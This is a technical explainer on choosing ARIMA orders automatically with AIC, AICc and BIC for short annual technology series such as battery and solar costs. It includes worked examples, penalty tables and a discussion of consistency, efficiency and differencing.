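# Choosing ARIMA orders automatically with AIC and BIC for short technology series

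## ARIMA models and the short series of technology forecasting

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models forecast a series of numbers using only its past values. Each model has three whole numbers, p, d and q, called its orders. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model first replaces each value with its change since the previous one, d times over, and then models the resulting series using p past values and q past random shocks. The orders must be chosen before the model can forecast. Traditionally a statistician chose them by looking at plots, but now a program often does. For example, the function auto.arima in the statistical language R chooses d with unit-root tests, and p and q with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The best-known criteria are AIC and BIC.

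A program that chooses ARIMA orders automatically has little data to work with in a technology series. Such a series might record the unit cost of a battery, the number of patent filings in a field, or the share of households that own a device. It has one observation a year, and typically 10 to 40 in total. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe their own cost series as often only 15 or 20 points long. Technology series also usually trend, sometimes enormously. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of a watt of solar module capacity fell from about 1,910 dollars in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 money.

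Forecasters work with logarithms over a range like that. On a log scale, a fall from 100 dollars to 90 is the same step as a fall from 10 dollars to 9, about −0.105, so a price that falls by a steady percentage forms a straight line. Forecasters also take logarithms of patent counts that grow by a percentage. A share of adopters is harder to model this way because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and a rising straight line eventually does.

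### The parts of the model

Take first a series that is already stationary, meaning that its mean, its variance and its autocorrelations (the correlations between the series and itself one, two or more steps earlier) do not change over time. An autoregressive model of order one, AR(1), is a regression of such a series on its own previous value:

xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here c is a constant, φ a coefficient and εₜ the shock of period t, a random draw with mean zero that nothing in the past helps to predict. Statisticians call a series of such shocks white noise. With φ = 0.5, half of any departure from the mean remains in the next year and a quarter in the year after. The coefficient must lie between −1 and 1 for the series to be stationary, because at exactly 1 departures never fade.

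A moving-average model of order one, MA(1), has the previous shock where the AR(1) has the previous value:

xₜ = c + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

A shock now affects the series for one further year and then has no effect. Nobody observes the shocks, so software has to reconstruct them from the data. It keeps θ between −1 and 1 because outside that range older observations would get more weight than recent ones in reconstructing the latest shock, as the OTexts textbook chapter *ARIMA models* explains.

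A falling log cost is not stationary, but its yearly changes may well be. Differencing therefore replaces yₜ with yₜ − yₜ₋₁. If the changes are not stationary either, one can difference again, though OTexts finds that more than two rounds are almost never necessary and warns that needless differencing creates autocorrelations that the original series does not have. Each round also removes one observation, which matters in a series of only twelve.

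When a series is differenced once, the drift μ is its average change per period. A drift of −0.10 in log cost means that cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year. The drift equals the constant c only when the model has no autoregressive term. With one such term, c = μ(1 − φ). R packages differ in whether they use μ or c.

Put together, and writing wₜ for the series after d rounds of differencing, the ARIMA(p,d,q) model is

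wₜ = c + Σᵢ φᵢwₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ + Σⱼ θⱼεₜ₋ⱼ

with i running from 1 to p and j from 1 to q. The variance of the shocks is one more unknown. An ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift therefore has six parameters, and a series of 15 years offers 14 changes from which to estimate them.

### Six costs by hand

Six invented yearly costs, falling from 99.5 to 60.3 dollars, illustrate the mechanics. The last column lists the shocks reconstructed using an MA(1) model with θ = 0.5.

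| Year | Log cost | Change | Change minus drift | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | | | |
| 2 | 4.54 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.040 |
| 3 | 4.45 | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 4.37 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.025 |
| 5 | 4.24 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.043 |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.019 |

The five changes add up to −0.50, so the estimated drift is −0.10. In that sum, every log cost cancels except the first and the last, so the estimate depends only on the two end points, and one unusual year at either end moves it. With drift and no other terms, the forecast log cost for year 7 is 4.10 − 0.10 = 4.00, or 54.6 dollars.

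If we add an AR(1) term with φ = 0.5, the constant is −0.10 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.05. The last change was −0.14, so the forecast change is −0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.14) = −0.12. That gives a log cost of 3.98, or 53.5 dollars.

We calculate the MA(1) term from the shocks, assuming a shock of zero before the first change. Each later shock is the change minus the drift, minus half the previous shock. The last shock is −0.019, so the forecast change is −0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.019), about −0.109, and the forecast cost is 54.1 dollars.

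The three forecasts are about a dollar apart. At a forecast horizon (the number of periods ahead) of ten years, they are still close: 22.2 dollars with drift alone, 21.3 with the AR term, and 22.0 with the MA term. The choices of drift and differencing matter much more. Without drift, the ARIMA(0,1,0) forecast stays at 60.3 dollars at every horizon. With two rounds of differencing and no other terms, the latest change of −0.14 repeats every year, and the cost after ten years is 14.9 dollars. In general, according to OTexts, the long-run forecast with d = 1 is flat if the model has no constant and a straight line if it has one, while with d = 2 it is a straight line even without a constant. A higher d also makes prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, widen faster.

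### Moore's law and exponential smoothing as special cases

The forecast from drift alone belongs to ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant, the random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ

On log cost this is a noisy form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore's original prediction concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but the generalised law has the cost of a technology falling at a constant exponential rate, so that log cost follows the line y₀ + μt. There are two obvious ways to add noise to that line. A regression on time scatters the observations around it, and a bad year leaves no trace in later years. In the random walk the shocks pile up:

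yₜ = y₀ + μt + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ

Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. It starts from the latest cost, whereas a regression starts from a fitted line, which the cost may have moved away from some time ago. In the example, a regression line through the six log costs gives a forecast of 56.6 dollars for year 7, two dollars more than the random walk forecast, because the year 6 cost was below the line.

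ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift adds one moving-average term to the plain random walk. Its forecast for next year is this year's value plus θ times this year's forecast error. If ŷₜ is the forecast that the model gave for year t one year earlier, then

ŷₜ₊₁ = yₜ + θ(yₜ − ŷₜ) = (1 + θ)yₜ − θŷₜ

If α = 1 + θ, the right-hand side becomes αyₜ + (1 − α)ŷₜ, which is simple exponential smoothing. This method moves the forecast part of the way towards each new observation and uses the result as the forecast for every horizon. Some software writes the moving-average term with a minus sign, so that θ equals 1 − α, as in SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*. A reader comparing output from two programs should therefore check the sign first.

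A flat forecast is a poor fit for a steadily falling cost, and Farmer and Lafond keep the drift when they use ARIMA(0,1,1). They also find good evidence of positive autocorrelation in the yearly changes, which corresponds to a positive θ. Exponential smoothing with the usual α between 0 and 1 corresponds to a negative θ. A positive θ has the opposite effect to smoothing, because after a larger fall than expected the model forecasts that the next fall will also be slightly larger than the drift alone implies. Part of the autocorrelation may arise because many yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes successive yearly changes correlated even when the underlying changes are independent.

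### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model with those values assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values that maximize it. Programs work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, and AIC and BIC are both calculated from the maximum log-likelihood.

The search for the maximum likelihood can fail because no formula gives the maximum and the likelihood surface often has several peaks. The standard routines in R and Python start from a rough least-squares estimate and climb, so they can stop at a lower peak. Wheeler and Ionides (2024), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, simulated 36,000 series of 50 to 1,000 observations from known models without differencing. They gave R's routine the correct p and q, then searched again from many random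 starting points. R's routine had missed the highest peak in at least 20.8 per cent of the series. The figure was 55.1 per cent for series with 50 observations and p = q = 3. Failures were more common with fewer observations and higher orders. They can make a larger model appear to have a lower maximum likelihood than a smaller model it contains, which is mathematically impossible, so comparing orders by these likelihoods can mislead. Technology series are shorter than any in the simulation, though the models fitted to them are often smaller too.

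### The Box-Jenkins procedure

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised ARIMA models in 1970 with *Time Series Analysis: Forecasting and Control*, which also gave analysts a routine for finding the orders by hand. The introduction to Part Two of the fourth edition, *Stochastic Model Building*, divides this routine into three stages. In identification, the analyst uses the data, and anything known about how they arose, to choose a small set of candidate models with few parameters. In estimation, the analyst fits these models. In diagnostic checking, the analyst looks for faults in the fitted model, mainly patterns left in its residuals, and returns to the first stage if there are any.

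Identification relies on two plots of the differenced series. The autocorrelation function, or ACF, shows the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The partial autocorrelation function, or PACF, shows the same correlation after removing the effect of the steps in between; its value at lag k is the last coefficient of a fitted AR(k) model. Each kind of process leaves a typical pattern:

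| Process | ACF | PACF |
|---|---|---|
| AR(p) | fades gradually | stops after lag p |
| MA(q) | stops after lag q | fades gradually |
| both terms present | fades gradually | fades gradually |

The last row is a weak spot, since two fading plots do not reveal either order.

MathWorks' *Programmatically Select ARIMA Model for Time Series Using Box-Jenkins Methodology* applies the method to the logged Australian consumer price index, quarterly from 1972 to 1991, where it works well. The series rises over time, so the example takes a first difference. The ACF of the differenced series decays quickly and the PACF cuts off after lag 2, which suggests ARIMA(2,1,0). The fitted autoregressive coefficients are 0.21 and 0.34, both statistically significant, and the residuals are approximately normal and uncorrelated.

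To decide where a plot "stops", the analyst needs to know how large a correlation can arise by chance. For white noise of length n, about 95 per cent of the sample autocorrelations fall within plus or minus 2 divided by the square root of n, and software draws this band on the plot. For the Australian index, with roughly 80 quarters, the band is ±0.22, so a partial autocorrelation of about 0.34 at lag 2 falls outside it. With 15 annual observations the band is ±0.52, and the same 0.34 would look like noise. The band is ±0.63 at 10 observations and still ±0.32 at 40.

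With 15 points, few plausible processes have autocorrelations outside the ±0.52 band. An AR(1) with φ = 0.5 has true autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at the first three lags, which are all inside it. The true lag-1 autocorrelation of an MA(1) is θ/(1 + θ²), which never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so it is always inside the band too. Sampling error will occasionally push an estimate outside, but it does that for white noise as well. An analyst who follows the rules on such a series will usually see no spikes outside the band in either plot and choose p = q = 0, whatever the process was.

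Longer annual series can be ambiguous too. In an OTexts exercise on the exports of the Central African Republic, the PACF suggests ARIMA(2,1,0) and the ACF suggests ARIMA(0,1,3), and the two fit almost equally well. OTexts finally adopts ARIMA(3,1,0), whose forecasts look much like those of a random walk. Some ambiguity is mathematical. Wheeler and Ionides give an ARMA(1,1) and an ARMA(2,2) that have quite different coefficients but are the same process, because a common factor cancels.

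Advice on a minimum length varies. StatsRef's *ARMA and ARIMA (Box-Jenkins) models* reports that people often recommend 50 or more time steps, which would rule out nearly every technology series. *Forecasting very short time series* rejects such thresholds, including the popular 30, and says the minimum depends on the number of parameters and the amount of noise in the data. This is the better guide, because a random walk with drift needs only a mean and a variance, which ten steady years may supply, while estimating six parameters from the same ten years would be close to guesswork. O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, the chapter on prediction in Box and Jenkins's book, treats the fitted model as if it were exactly right, because errors in the parameters do little harm unless the data points are few.

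### Hindcasts and percentage errors

A good fit to past data is weak evidence of forecasting ability, especially when the model has many parameters and the series covers few years. Forecasters usually address this with a hindcast, which is a forecast made using only the data up to an earlier date and scored against what followed. Suppose a series runs for 15 years and the forecaster wants at least six years of data before each forecast. The first forecast is made at the end of year 6, the next at the end of year 7, and so on to year 14. This gives nine forecasts one year ahead but only five that look five years ahead, and these overlap heavily. For a fair test of automatic order selection, the program must also choose p, d and q afresh at each date, because orders chosen on all 15 years would draw on data from after the forecast date.

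To score many forecasts at once, forecasters often use the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each forecast, take the error as a percentage of the actual value, drop the sign, and average:

MAPE = mean of |100 × (actual − forecast) / actual|

MAPE has no units, so it can be used to compare forecast errors for solar modules and hard disks. Most textbooks recommend it, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* lists several defects that matter for technology data. MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero and becomes very large when one is close to zero, as adoption shares are in their first years. A forecast of 2 per cent adoption when the actual figure is 1 per cent gives an error of 100 per cent, while the same one-point miss at 50 per cent adoption gives an error of 2 per cent.

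MAPE also requires a scale with a true zero, which a log scale lacks. If the cost in year 7 of the example is 57.4 dollars against the forecast of 54.6, the error is 4.9 per cent. Computed on the logs, 4.05 against 4.00, the error is 1.2 per cent, and if the costs were in cents, the same miss would give 0.6 per cent. The MAPE for a logged series is comparable with others only if it is computed after the forecasts are converted back into dollars, patents or adopters.

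## What theory says about AIC, AICc and BIC

Adding terms to an ARIMA model never lowers its maximum likelihood, so maximum likelihood alone is not enough to choose p and q. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated autoregressive series of order 3 and fitted models of every order from 1 to 15. The average error within the sample fell with each added term, whether the series had 100 observations or 3,000, but the error on new data was lowest at order 3.

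The penalties in information criteria correct for this. Four criteria are common, and the program picks the model with the lowest score on whichever one it uses. In the formulas, log L is the maximum log-likelihood, n is the number of observations left after differencing, and K is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the shocks. All logarithms are natural.

AIC = −2 log L + 2K

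AICc = −2 log L + 2Kn/(n − K − 1)

BIC = −2 log L + K log n

Hannan–Quinn = −2 log L + 2cK log log n, with c greater than 1

K equals p + q + 1, plus one if the model has a drift. A random walk with drift has K = 2, and an ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift has K = 6. Sources count parameters differently. IMSL's *Automatic ARIMA selection*, a documentation page for a numerical library, uses p + q + 1 and does not mention drift, while Ding and colleagues leave out the variance and adjust the AICc formula to match. Leaving the same parameter out of every model's count does not change the ranking by AIC or BIC, but it can change the ranking by AICc, because the AICc penalty for a parameter depends on how many others the model has. All four criteria can compare only models with the same d, since differencing changes the data.

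### AIC as an estimate of the fit to new data

Hirotugu Akaike set out AIC in a 1974 paper. AIC is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a model's probability distribution is from the true one. The divergence is the average, over data from the true process, of the log of the true density minus the log of the model's density. The true density is the same for every model, so the model with the smallest divergence has the highest average log-likelihood on new data.

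The new data aren't available, and the obvious substitute, log L, is too high because the software fits the parameters to the same observations it uses to measure the fit. AIC corrects for the average excess. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, outline the calculation, which expands the log-likelihood to second order around the best possible parameter values. On the old data, the estimates fit better than the best values by half the squared distance between the two, measured in units of sampling error. On new data, they fit worse by the same amount on average. In large samples, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which has mean K, so the two halves add up to K on average. AIC subtracts this K from log L, and multiplying by −2 to match the scale of the formula gives the penalty 2K.

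For example, suppose that n yearly changes have a known variance of 1 and the forecaster estimates only their mean. Their squared deviations from the estimated mean add up to n − 1 on average. The squared deviations of n new changes from the same estimated mean add up to n + 1 on average. The difference is 2, which is AIC's penalty for one parameter.

The derivation assumes that the model contains the true process or comes close to it. Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, describes a version by Takeuchi that drops this assumption and estimates the size of the penalty from the data. Ding and colleagues report that analysts rarely use it because of the computation it needs. A 15-year series would also provide very little data for estimating the penalty.

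### The small-sample correction

AIC's penalty of 2K is too small when n is small, mainly because the variance is also unknown. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai derived the corrected criterion, AICc, for regressions and autoregressions in 1989.

For a random walk with drift and normally distributed shocks, we can work out the correction exactly. The model has two parameters, the drift and the variance σ². On the old data, −2 log L equals n log(2πσ̂²) + n, where σ̂² is the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance. For n new changes the first term stays the same, and the second becomes the sum of their squared deviations from the estimated drift, divided by σ̂². That sum is (n + 1)σ² on average. But σ̂² tends to be too small, and the average of σ²/σ̂² is n/(n − 3). The gap between new and old data is therefore

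n(n + 1)/(n − 3) − n = 4n/(n − 3)

which is AICc's penalty for K = 2. With 20 annual observations and hence 19 changes, it comes to 4.75, against 4 under AIC.

The formula is only approximate for models with autoregressive or moving-average terms. Hurvich and Tsai (1993), in *A corrected Akaike information criterion for vector autoregressive model selection*, extended the correction to models of several series at once. They described it as an approximately unbiased estimate of the expected Kullback–Leibler information and found that it gave better order choices than AIC in small samples.

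AICc can also be written as AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1). The added term approaches zero as n grows and becomes infinite when K reaches n − 1. AICc therefore rules out an ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift for a series of eight years, which has seven annual changes.

### BIC as an approximate model probability

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 for a different purpose, to find the model that is most probable given the data. In Bayesian statistics, each model has a prior probability and each parameter has a prior distribution. If all the models have the same prior probability, the most probable one given the data is the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters rather than taken at its maximum. A model with many parameters spreads its prior over many combinations of values, most of which fit badly, and this lowers the average.

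BIC approximates that average. Near its peak, the likelihood is roughly bell-shaped, with a width in each direction proportional to 1/√n. The volume under the bell is then proportional to its height, L, times one width for each of the K parameters, which gives a factor of n to the power −K/2. The log marginal likelihood is therefore log L − (K/2) log n, plus terms that do not grow with n. Dropping those terms and multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

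In short series the dropped terms matter. If a model gains one parameter θ, the fuller approximation gives it a cost of

log n − log 2π + log J − 2 log π(θ̂)

where J is the information about θ in each observation and π(θ̂) is the prior density at the estimate. Take 19 changes with a known drift and variance, and an AR(1) coefficient φ estimated at 0.5. The first three terms are 2.94, −1.84 and 0.29. If the forecaster considers all values of φ between −1 and 1 equally likely, the prior density is 0.5, the last term is 1.39, and the total cost is 2.78. This is close to BIC's 2.94. If the forecaster is sure that φ is positive, the density is 1 and the cost falls to 1.39, which is less than AIC's 2. So a reasonable change in the prior matters more here than the choice between AIC and BIC.

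### What one more term costs

The table below shows how much each added parameter raises the penalty for series of 20 and 15 annual observations, each differenced once (n = 19 and n = 14).

| Parameters | AIC | BIC, n = 19 | AICc, n = 19 | BIC, n = 14 | AICc, n = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.64 | 3.31 |
| 3 to 4 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.26 | 2.64 | 4.04 |
| 4 to 5 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.76 | 2.64 | 5.06 |
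| 5 to 6 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 4.38 | 2.64 | 6.50 |

Which of the three criteria is strictest depends on the length of the series, although people usually describe BIC as the strictest. With 18 changes or fewer, AICc is stricter than BIC from the first added term on. With 19 changes (n = 19), BIC is stricter only for the first added term, by 0.09. BIC is stricter at every step in the table only from 28 changes upwards. For a series of 40 years, each step adds 3.66 to the penalty under BIC and between 2.35 and 2.81 under AICc. Below n = 8, BIC is milder even than AIC, because the logarithm of 7 is 1.95 and AIC's penalty is 2 per parameter. The Hannan–Quinn penalty, with c just above 1, is about 2.16 per parameter at n = 19 and 1.94 at n = 14, so it is nearly the same as AIC on technology series.

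These penalties determine how much an added term must improve the fit. With normal shocks, −2 log L is approximately n log σ̂² plus a constant, so at n = 19 a first added term must reduce the estimated shock variance by about 10 per cent under AIC and about 14 per cent under AICc or BIC. An autoregressive term reduces it by roughly φ̂², so |φ̂| must be at least 0.32 under AIC, 0.37 under AICc and 0.38 under BIC. On a Box–Jenkins plot of 19 changes, the chance band is ±0.46. All three criteria therefore admit some first terms that an analyst using the plot would tend to leave out. At n = 14 the thresholds are 0.37 under AIC, 0.46 under AICc and 0.41 under BIC, and the band is ±0.53.

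We can also read each criterion as a significance test. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2015) shows that comparing two autoregressions one order apart by AIC amounts to testing the extra term at the 15.73 per cent level. For BIC, the level falls as the series gets longer, from 3.19 per cent at 100 observations to 0.24 per cent at 10,000. The same large-sample calculation gives BIC a level of about 9 per cent at n = 19 and 10 per cent at n = 14, both more lenient than the usual 5 per cent.

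### Consistency: finding the true order

Statisticians defend BIC mainly because it is consistent. A selection method is consistent if the probability that it picks the true model tends to one as n grows. This definition assumes that at least one candidate describes the process exactly. If several do, the true model is the smallest of them.

In long series, an unneeded autoregressive term lowers −2 log L by a chance amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which does not depend on the series length n. BIC's penalty for the term is log n, which eventually exceeds almost any such amount. A term that belongs in the model lowers −2 log L by an amount proportional to n, which eventually exceeds log n. Given enough data, BIC therefore excludes unneeded terms and keeps those that belong.

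Any penalty per parameter that grows without limit, but more slowly than n, has this effect. Hannan and Quinn looked for the slowest growth that gives strong consistency, meaning that, with probability one, the chosen order settles on the true one as data accumulate. They found a threshold of 2 log log n, so their criterion uses a penalty of 2c log log n per parameter, with c greater than 1.

AIC is not consistent, because its penalty per term stays at 2 as the series gets longer. In 1976 Ritei Shibata studied how AIC selects the order of an autoregression that has a finite true order. As the series grows, the probability of choosing too low an order goes to zero, but the probability of choosing too high an order does not. The chance of picking the true order tends to about 84 per cent if the candidates include only one order above it, 79 per cent if they include two, and about 71 per cent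 if they include many. Shibata reports that other statisticians extended the result to ARMA and ARIMA models.

If the software fits an ARMA(1,1) to white noise, the autoregressive and moving-average terms can cancel, as in the example from Wheeler and Ionides, so the data cannot determine the coefficients. Hannan proved that in this case the maximum likelihood estimates move towards 1 or −1 as the series grows, so the usual chi-squared argument fails. An ARIMA(1,1,1) fitted to technology costs that follow a random walk with drift has the same problem, because the yearly changes in those costs are white noise around a constant.

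Shibata considers consistency a meaningful aim only when the true system is known to be simple and one of the candidate models describes it exactly, and few people would claim that battery costs meet those conditions.

### Efficiency: forecasting as well as the best candidate

AIC has a different guarantee, asymptotic efficiency, which concerns forecasts. Even a perfect model has a one-step-ahead mean squared error of σ², the variance of the next shock, so the choice of model affects only the excess over σ². A method is asymptotically efficient if, as n grows, the excess error of the model it picks becomes as small as that of the best candidate.

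For an autoregression of order k, the excess is approximately

kσ²/N + misfit(k)

where N is the number of observations available for the fit. The first part is the price of estimating k coefficients. The second is the error from leaving out longer lags, and it shrinks as k rises. The best order balances the two.

*Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters* (Shibata, 1980) derives the lowest excess error that any selection rule can reach in the limit, and proves that a close relative of AIC reaches it. The key assumption is that the true autoregression has infinitely many terms, so every candidate is an approximation and the best order keeps rising as data accumulate. An MA(1) process meets this assumption if the candidates are all autoregressions. Automatic ARIMA software also considers moving-average terms, so its candidates include the exact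 MA(1) model.

Shibata's theorem is awkward for forecasters because it covers choosing the order on one series and predicting an independent copy of it. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, proved that AIC is also efficient for predicting the next value of the series used to choose the order. Their proof requires a stationary process, infinitely many non-zero coefficients that fade fast enough, shocks whose moments are all finite, and a maximum order that rises slightly more slowly than the square root of n. The excess error can differ between the two settings. For a random walk whose coefficient is estimated by least squares, the excess error on the same series is only about 15 per cent of that on an independent copy. According to the bridging paper by Ding and colleagues, a later proof by Ing, Sin and Yu covers integrated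 autoregressions, which are closer to an undifferenced cost series.

Hurvich and Tsai's AICc is also asymptotically efficient when the true model is infinite-dimensional. When the true model is finite-dimensional, they found that AICc chooses the order better than any other asymptotically efficient method.

Ing and Wei also simulated series from 24 different ARMA(1,1) processes, with 20,000 repetitions each, and let AIC choose among autoregressions. At n = 60, the excess error after selection was between 1.23 and 3.48 times that of the best fixed order. At n = 1,000, it was between 1.26 and 1.99 times, still well above the limit of 1. The worst ratios came from processes that were nearly white noise, where the best order has very little excess error. If that excess is 2 per cent of σ², for instance, a ratio of 3.48 raises it only to 7 per cent.

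The excess is usually a small part of the total error. At n = 19, each unneeded coefficient adds roughly one nineteenth of σ² to the mean squared error one year ahead, which raises the typical error by about 2.5 per cent. One unneeded term does little harm, but four would raise the typical error by about 10 per cent, and probably more in a series this short.

The efficiency results also depend on how quickly the autoregressive coefficients fade. They fade exponentially in any ARMA process with a moving-average term. Ing and Wei show that in this case any fixed penalty per parameter above 1 is efficient, not only AIC's 2. *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (Ing, 2007) adds that Hannan–Quinn is also efficient in this case, but BIC is not. A penalty of 2 has an advantage over other fixed penalties only when the coefficients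 fade more slowly, as a power of the lag.

### Whether one criterion can have both strengths

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that a consistent criterion, meaning one that finds the true model if there is one and there is enough data, cannot also guarantee the best possible forecasts in regression. Its worst-case error over all possible values of the true coefficients shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate, which AIC achieves.

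Leaving out a small true coefficient φ adds about φ²σ² to the forecast error, and estimating it adds about σ²/n. BIC tends to leave φ out when φ² is below roughly (log n)/n. Just below that threshold, leaving it out adds about log n times as much error as estimating it would. This factor is 2.6 at n = 14 and 6.9 at n = 1,000, and it rises without limit. Under AIC the factor is about 2 at any length. The conflict that Yang proved is therefore mild in short series.

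*Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* argues that the result matters less than it seems, because the conflict arises only for extreme, even pathological, parameter values and a criterion can have both properties once these are excluded. In the example above, these values lie just below φ = 0.08 when n = 1,000. When n = 19, they lie just below 0.39, which would be an ordinary autocorrelation for yearly changes.

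Yang's theorem still allows a weaker combination. Shibata defined efficiency for one fixed process at a time, and a criterion can be efficient in that sense for both finite and infinite processes. Ing's two-stage method, a hybrid of AIC and a BIC-like criterion, achieves this, as does the bridge criterion of Ding and colleagues, which penalizes the first terms heavily and later ones lightly. In their 2018 overview, they compared it with AIC and BIC on simulated series of 500 observations. Efficiency in the table is the excess error of the best candidate divided by that of the chosen one, so 1 is perfect.

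| True process | AIC | Bridge | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| MA(1) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| AR(10) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The bridge criterion does well here, but its penalty per added term falls as the order rises, while AICc's rises. The bridge criterion is therefore better suited to long series than short ones.

A forecaster might hope to avoid the whole dispute by choosing the order with the smallest hindcast errors. Asymptotically, this turns out to be another penalty. Ing studied the sum of squared one-step forecast errors, scored from a fraction δ of the way through the series. For fixed δ in long series, choosing the order by this sum is equivalent to a penalty per parameter of about

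1 + log(1/δ)/(1 − δ)

In the earlier example of hindcasts on a 15-year series, the first forecast comes at the end of year 6, after 5 of the 14 changes, so δ is 0.36. The implied penalty is 2.6, almost the same as BIC's 2.64. If the scoring starts later, the penalty falls towards AIC's 2.

### The theorems at 15 observations

Both guarantees hold in the limit as n grows, and neither specifies how close a series of a given length is to that limit. The efficiency theorems let the number of candidate orders grow with the data. Ing and Wei's simulations set the maximum order at the square root of n, rounded down, which gives 7 at n = 60 and 3 at n = 14. Consistency relies on log n becoming large, but log n is only 2.64 at n = 14.

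Knowing whether the true process is finite doesn't help much either. In the simulations with a true order of 10, Ding and colleagues found that lower orders forecast better at both 100 and 500 observations, because estimating ten coefficients added more error than it removed. The true order forecast best only at 2,000 observations. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) reports similar reversals in regression, where AIC did much better than BIC for some finite true functions and BIC could be much more accurate for an infinite one.

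The same thing happens with a single coefficient in a technology series. With 14 changes, estimating an AR(1) coefficient adds roughly σ²/14 to the mean squared error, and leaving it out adds φ²σ²/(1 − φ²). These two amounts are equal when φ is about 0.26. If the true φ is 0.2, ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift is the correct model, but the random walk with drift gives better forecasts on average. A forecaster with 15 years of data should therefore prefer the random walk, even though a consistent criterion would eventually choose the ARIMA(1,1,0) as the series grew longer.

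A term with a stronger coefficient is worth including but hard to detect. When φ is 0.5, adding the term lowers −2 log L by about 5 on average at n = 14, with a standard deviation of about 4. The penalty for the term is 2 under AIC, 2.64 under BIC and 3.31 under AICc, so whether the program includes it often depends on chance. Shibata wrote that the criteria are difficult to compare theoretically for a fixed number of observations, and that the only available results come from simulations.

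## Choosing the number of differences

A program has to set d before it can use AIC, AICc or BIC to choose p and q. The choice of d matters most in long forecasts, because the effects of d and the constant last, while those of the autoregressive and moving-average terms fade after the first few years.

The table below applies the long-run shapes listed in the Research tips blog post *Constants and ARIMA models in R* to the six invented costs used earlier. All the models have p = q = 0. The last column gives the variance of the forecast error ten years ahead, in units of the shock variance σ², assuming the parameters are known.

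| d | Constant | Long-run forecast of log cost | Cost ten years ahead | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | zero | $1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | mean of the series | $80.10 | 1 |
| 1 | no | latest level | $60.30 | 10 |
| 1 | yes | straight line with the average slope | $22.20 | 10 |
| 2 | no | straight line with the latest slope | $14.90 | 385 |
| 2 | yes | quadratic curve | $5.00 | 385 |

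With d = 1, every future shock stays in the level, so the error after h years is the sum of h shocks and its variance is hσ². With d = 2, a shock permanently alters the yearly change. By year h the first shock has entered the level h times, the second h − 1 times, and so on, so the variance is σ²(1² + 2² + … + h²) = σ²h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6. For h = 10, this is 385σ², compared with 10σ² for d = 1.

The estimated shock variances in the example are nearly equal, 0.00092 with d = 1 and 0.00090 with d = 2, but the 95 per cent prediction interval for the cost ten years ahead runs from about 18 to 27 dollars with one difference and from about 5 to 47 dollars with two. Both intervals are too narrow because they ignore errors in the estimated parameters. Estimating the drift from n changes adds h²/n times the shock variance to the variance of a forecast h years ahead. At ten years, this multiple is 20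 in the example and would be about 7 in a series of 15 years.

According to Research tips, R's forecasting functions allow no constant when d is 2, because a quadratic trend is particularly dangerous in a forecast.

### A trend line or a random walk

Trending costs may follow a fixed line with noise around it, or a random walk with drift. Diebold and Kilian (1997), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, write both as cases of one model:

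yₜ = a + bt + xₜ, with xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If ρ is 0, the series is the line plus independent noise. If ρ is 1, it has a unit root and is a random walk with drift b. For values in between, the series returns to its line, but perhaps slowly. With ρ = 0.9, 35 per cent of any gap from the line remains after ten years.

The table shows how much the wrong choice increases forecast error with 15 annual observations. It gives the average squared forecast error in units of σ², including the error from estimating the line or the drift.

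| True process | Horizon | Forecast from fitted line | Forecast from random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line plus noise | 1 year | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Line plus noise | 10 years | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Random walk with drift | 1 year | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Random walk with drift | 10 years | 20.8 | 17.1 |

Neither mistake does serious harm to point forecasts, but fitting a line to costs that follow a random walk makes the prediction intervals much too narrow. The residuals are small because fitting tilts the line towards the data. The line model therefore predicts an average squared error of about 2.4 ten years ahead, while the true figure is 20.8, so its intervals are only about a third as wide as they should be.

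R's auto.arima does not fit the fixed line by default. When d is 0, the model's constant is the mean of the series, not a trend. If a cost has been falling steadily, choosing d = 0 therefore produces a forecast that rises back towards the average of past costs, as in the second row of the first table.

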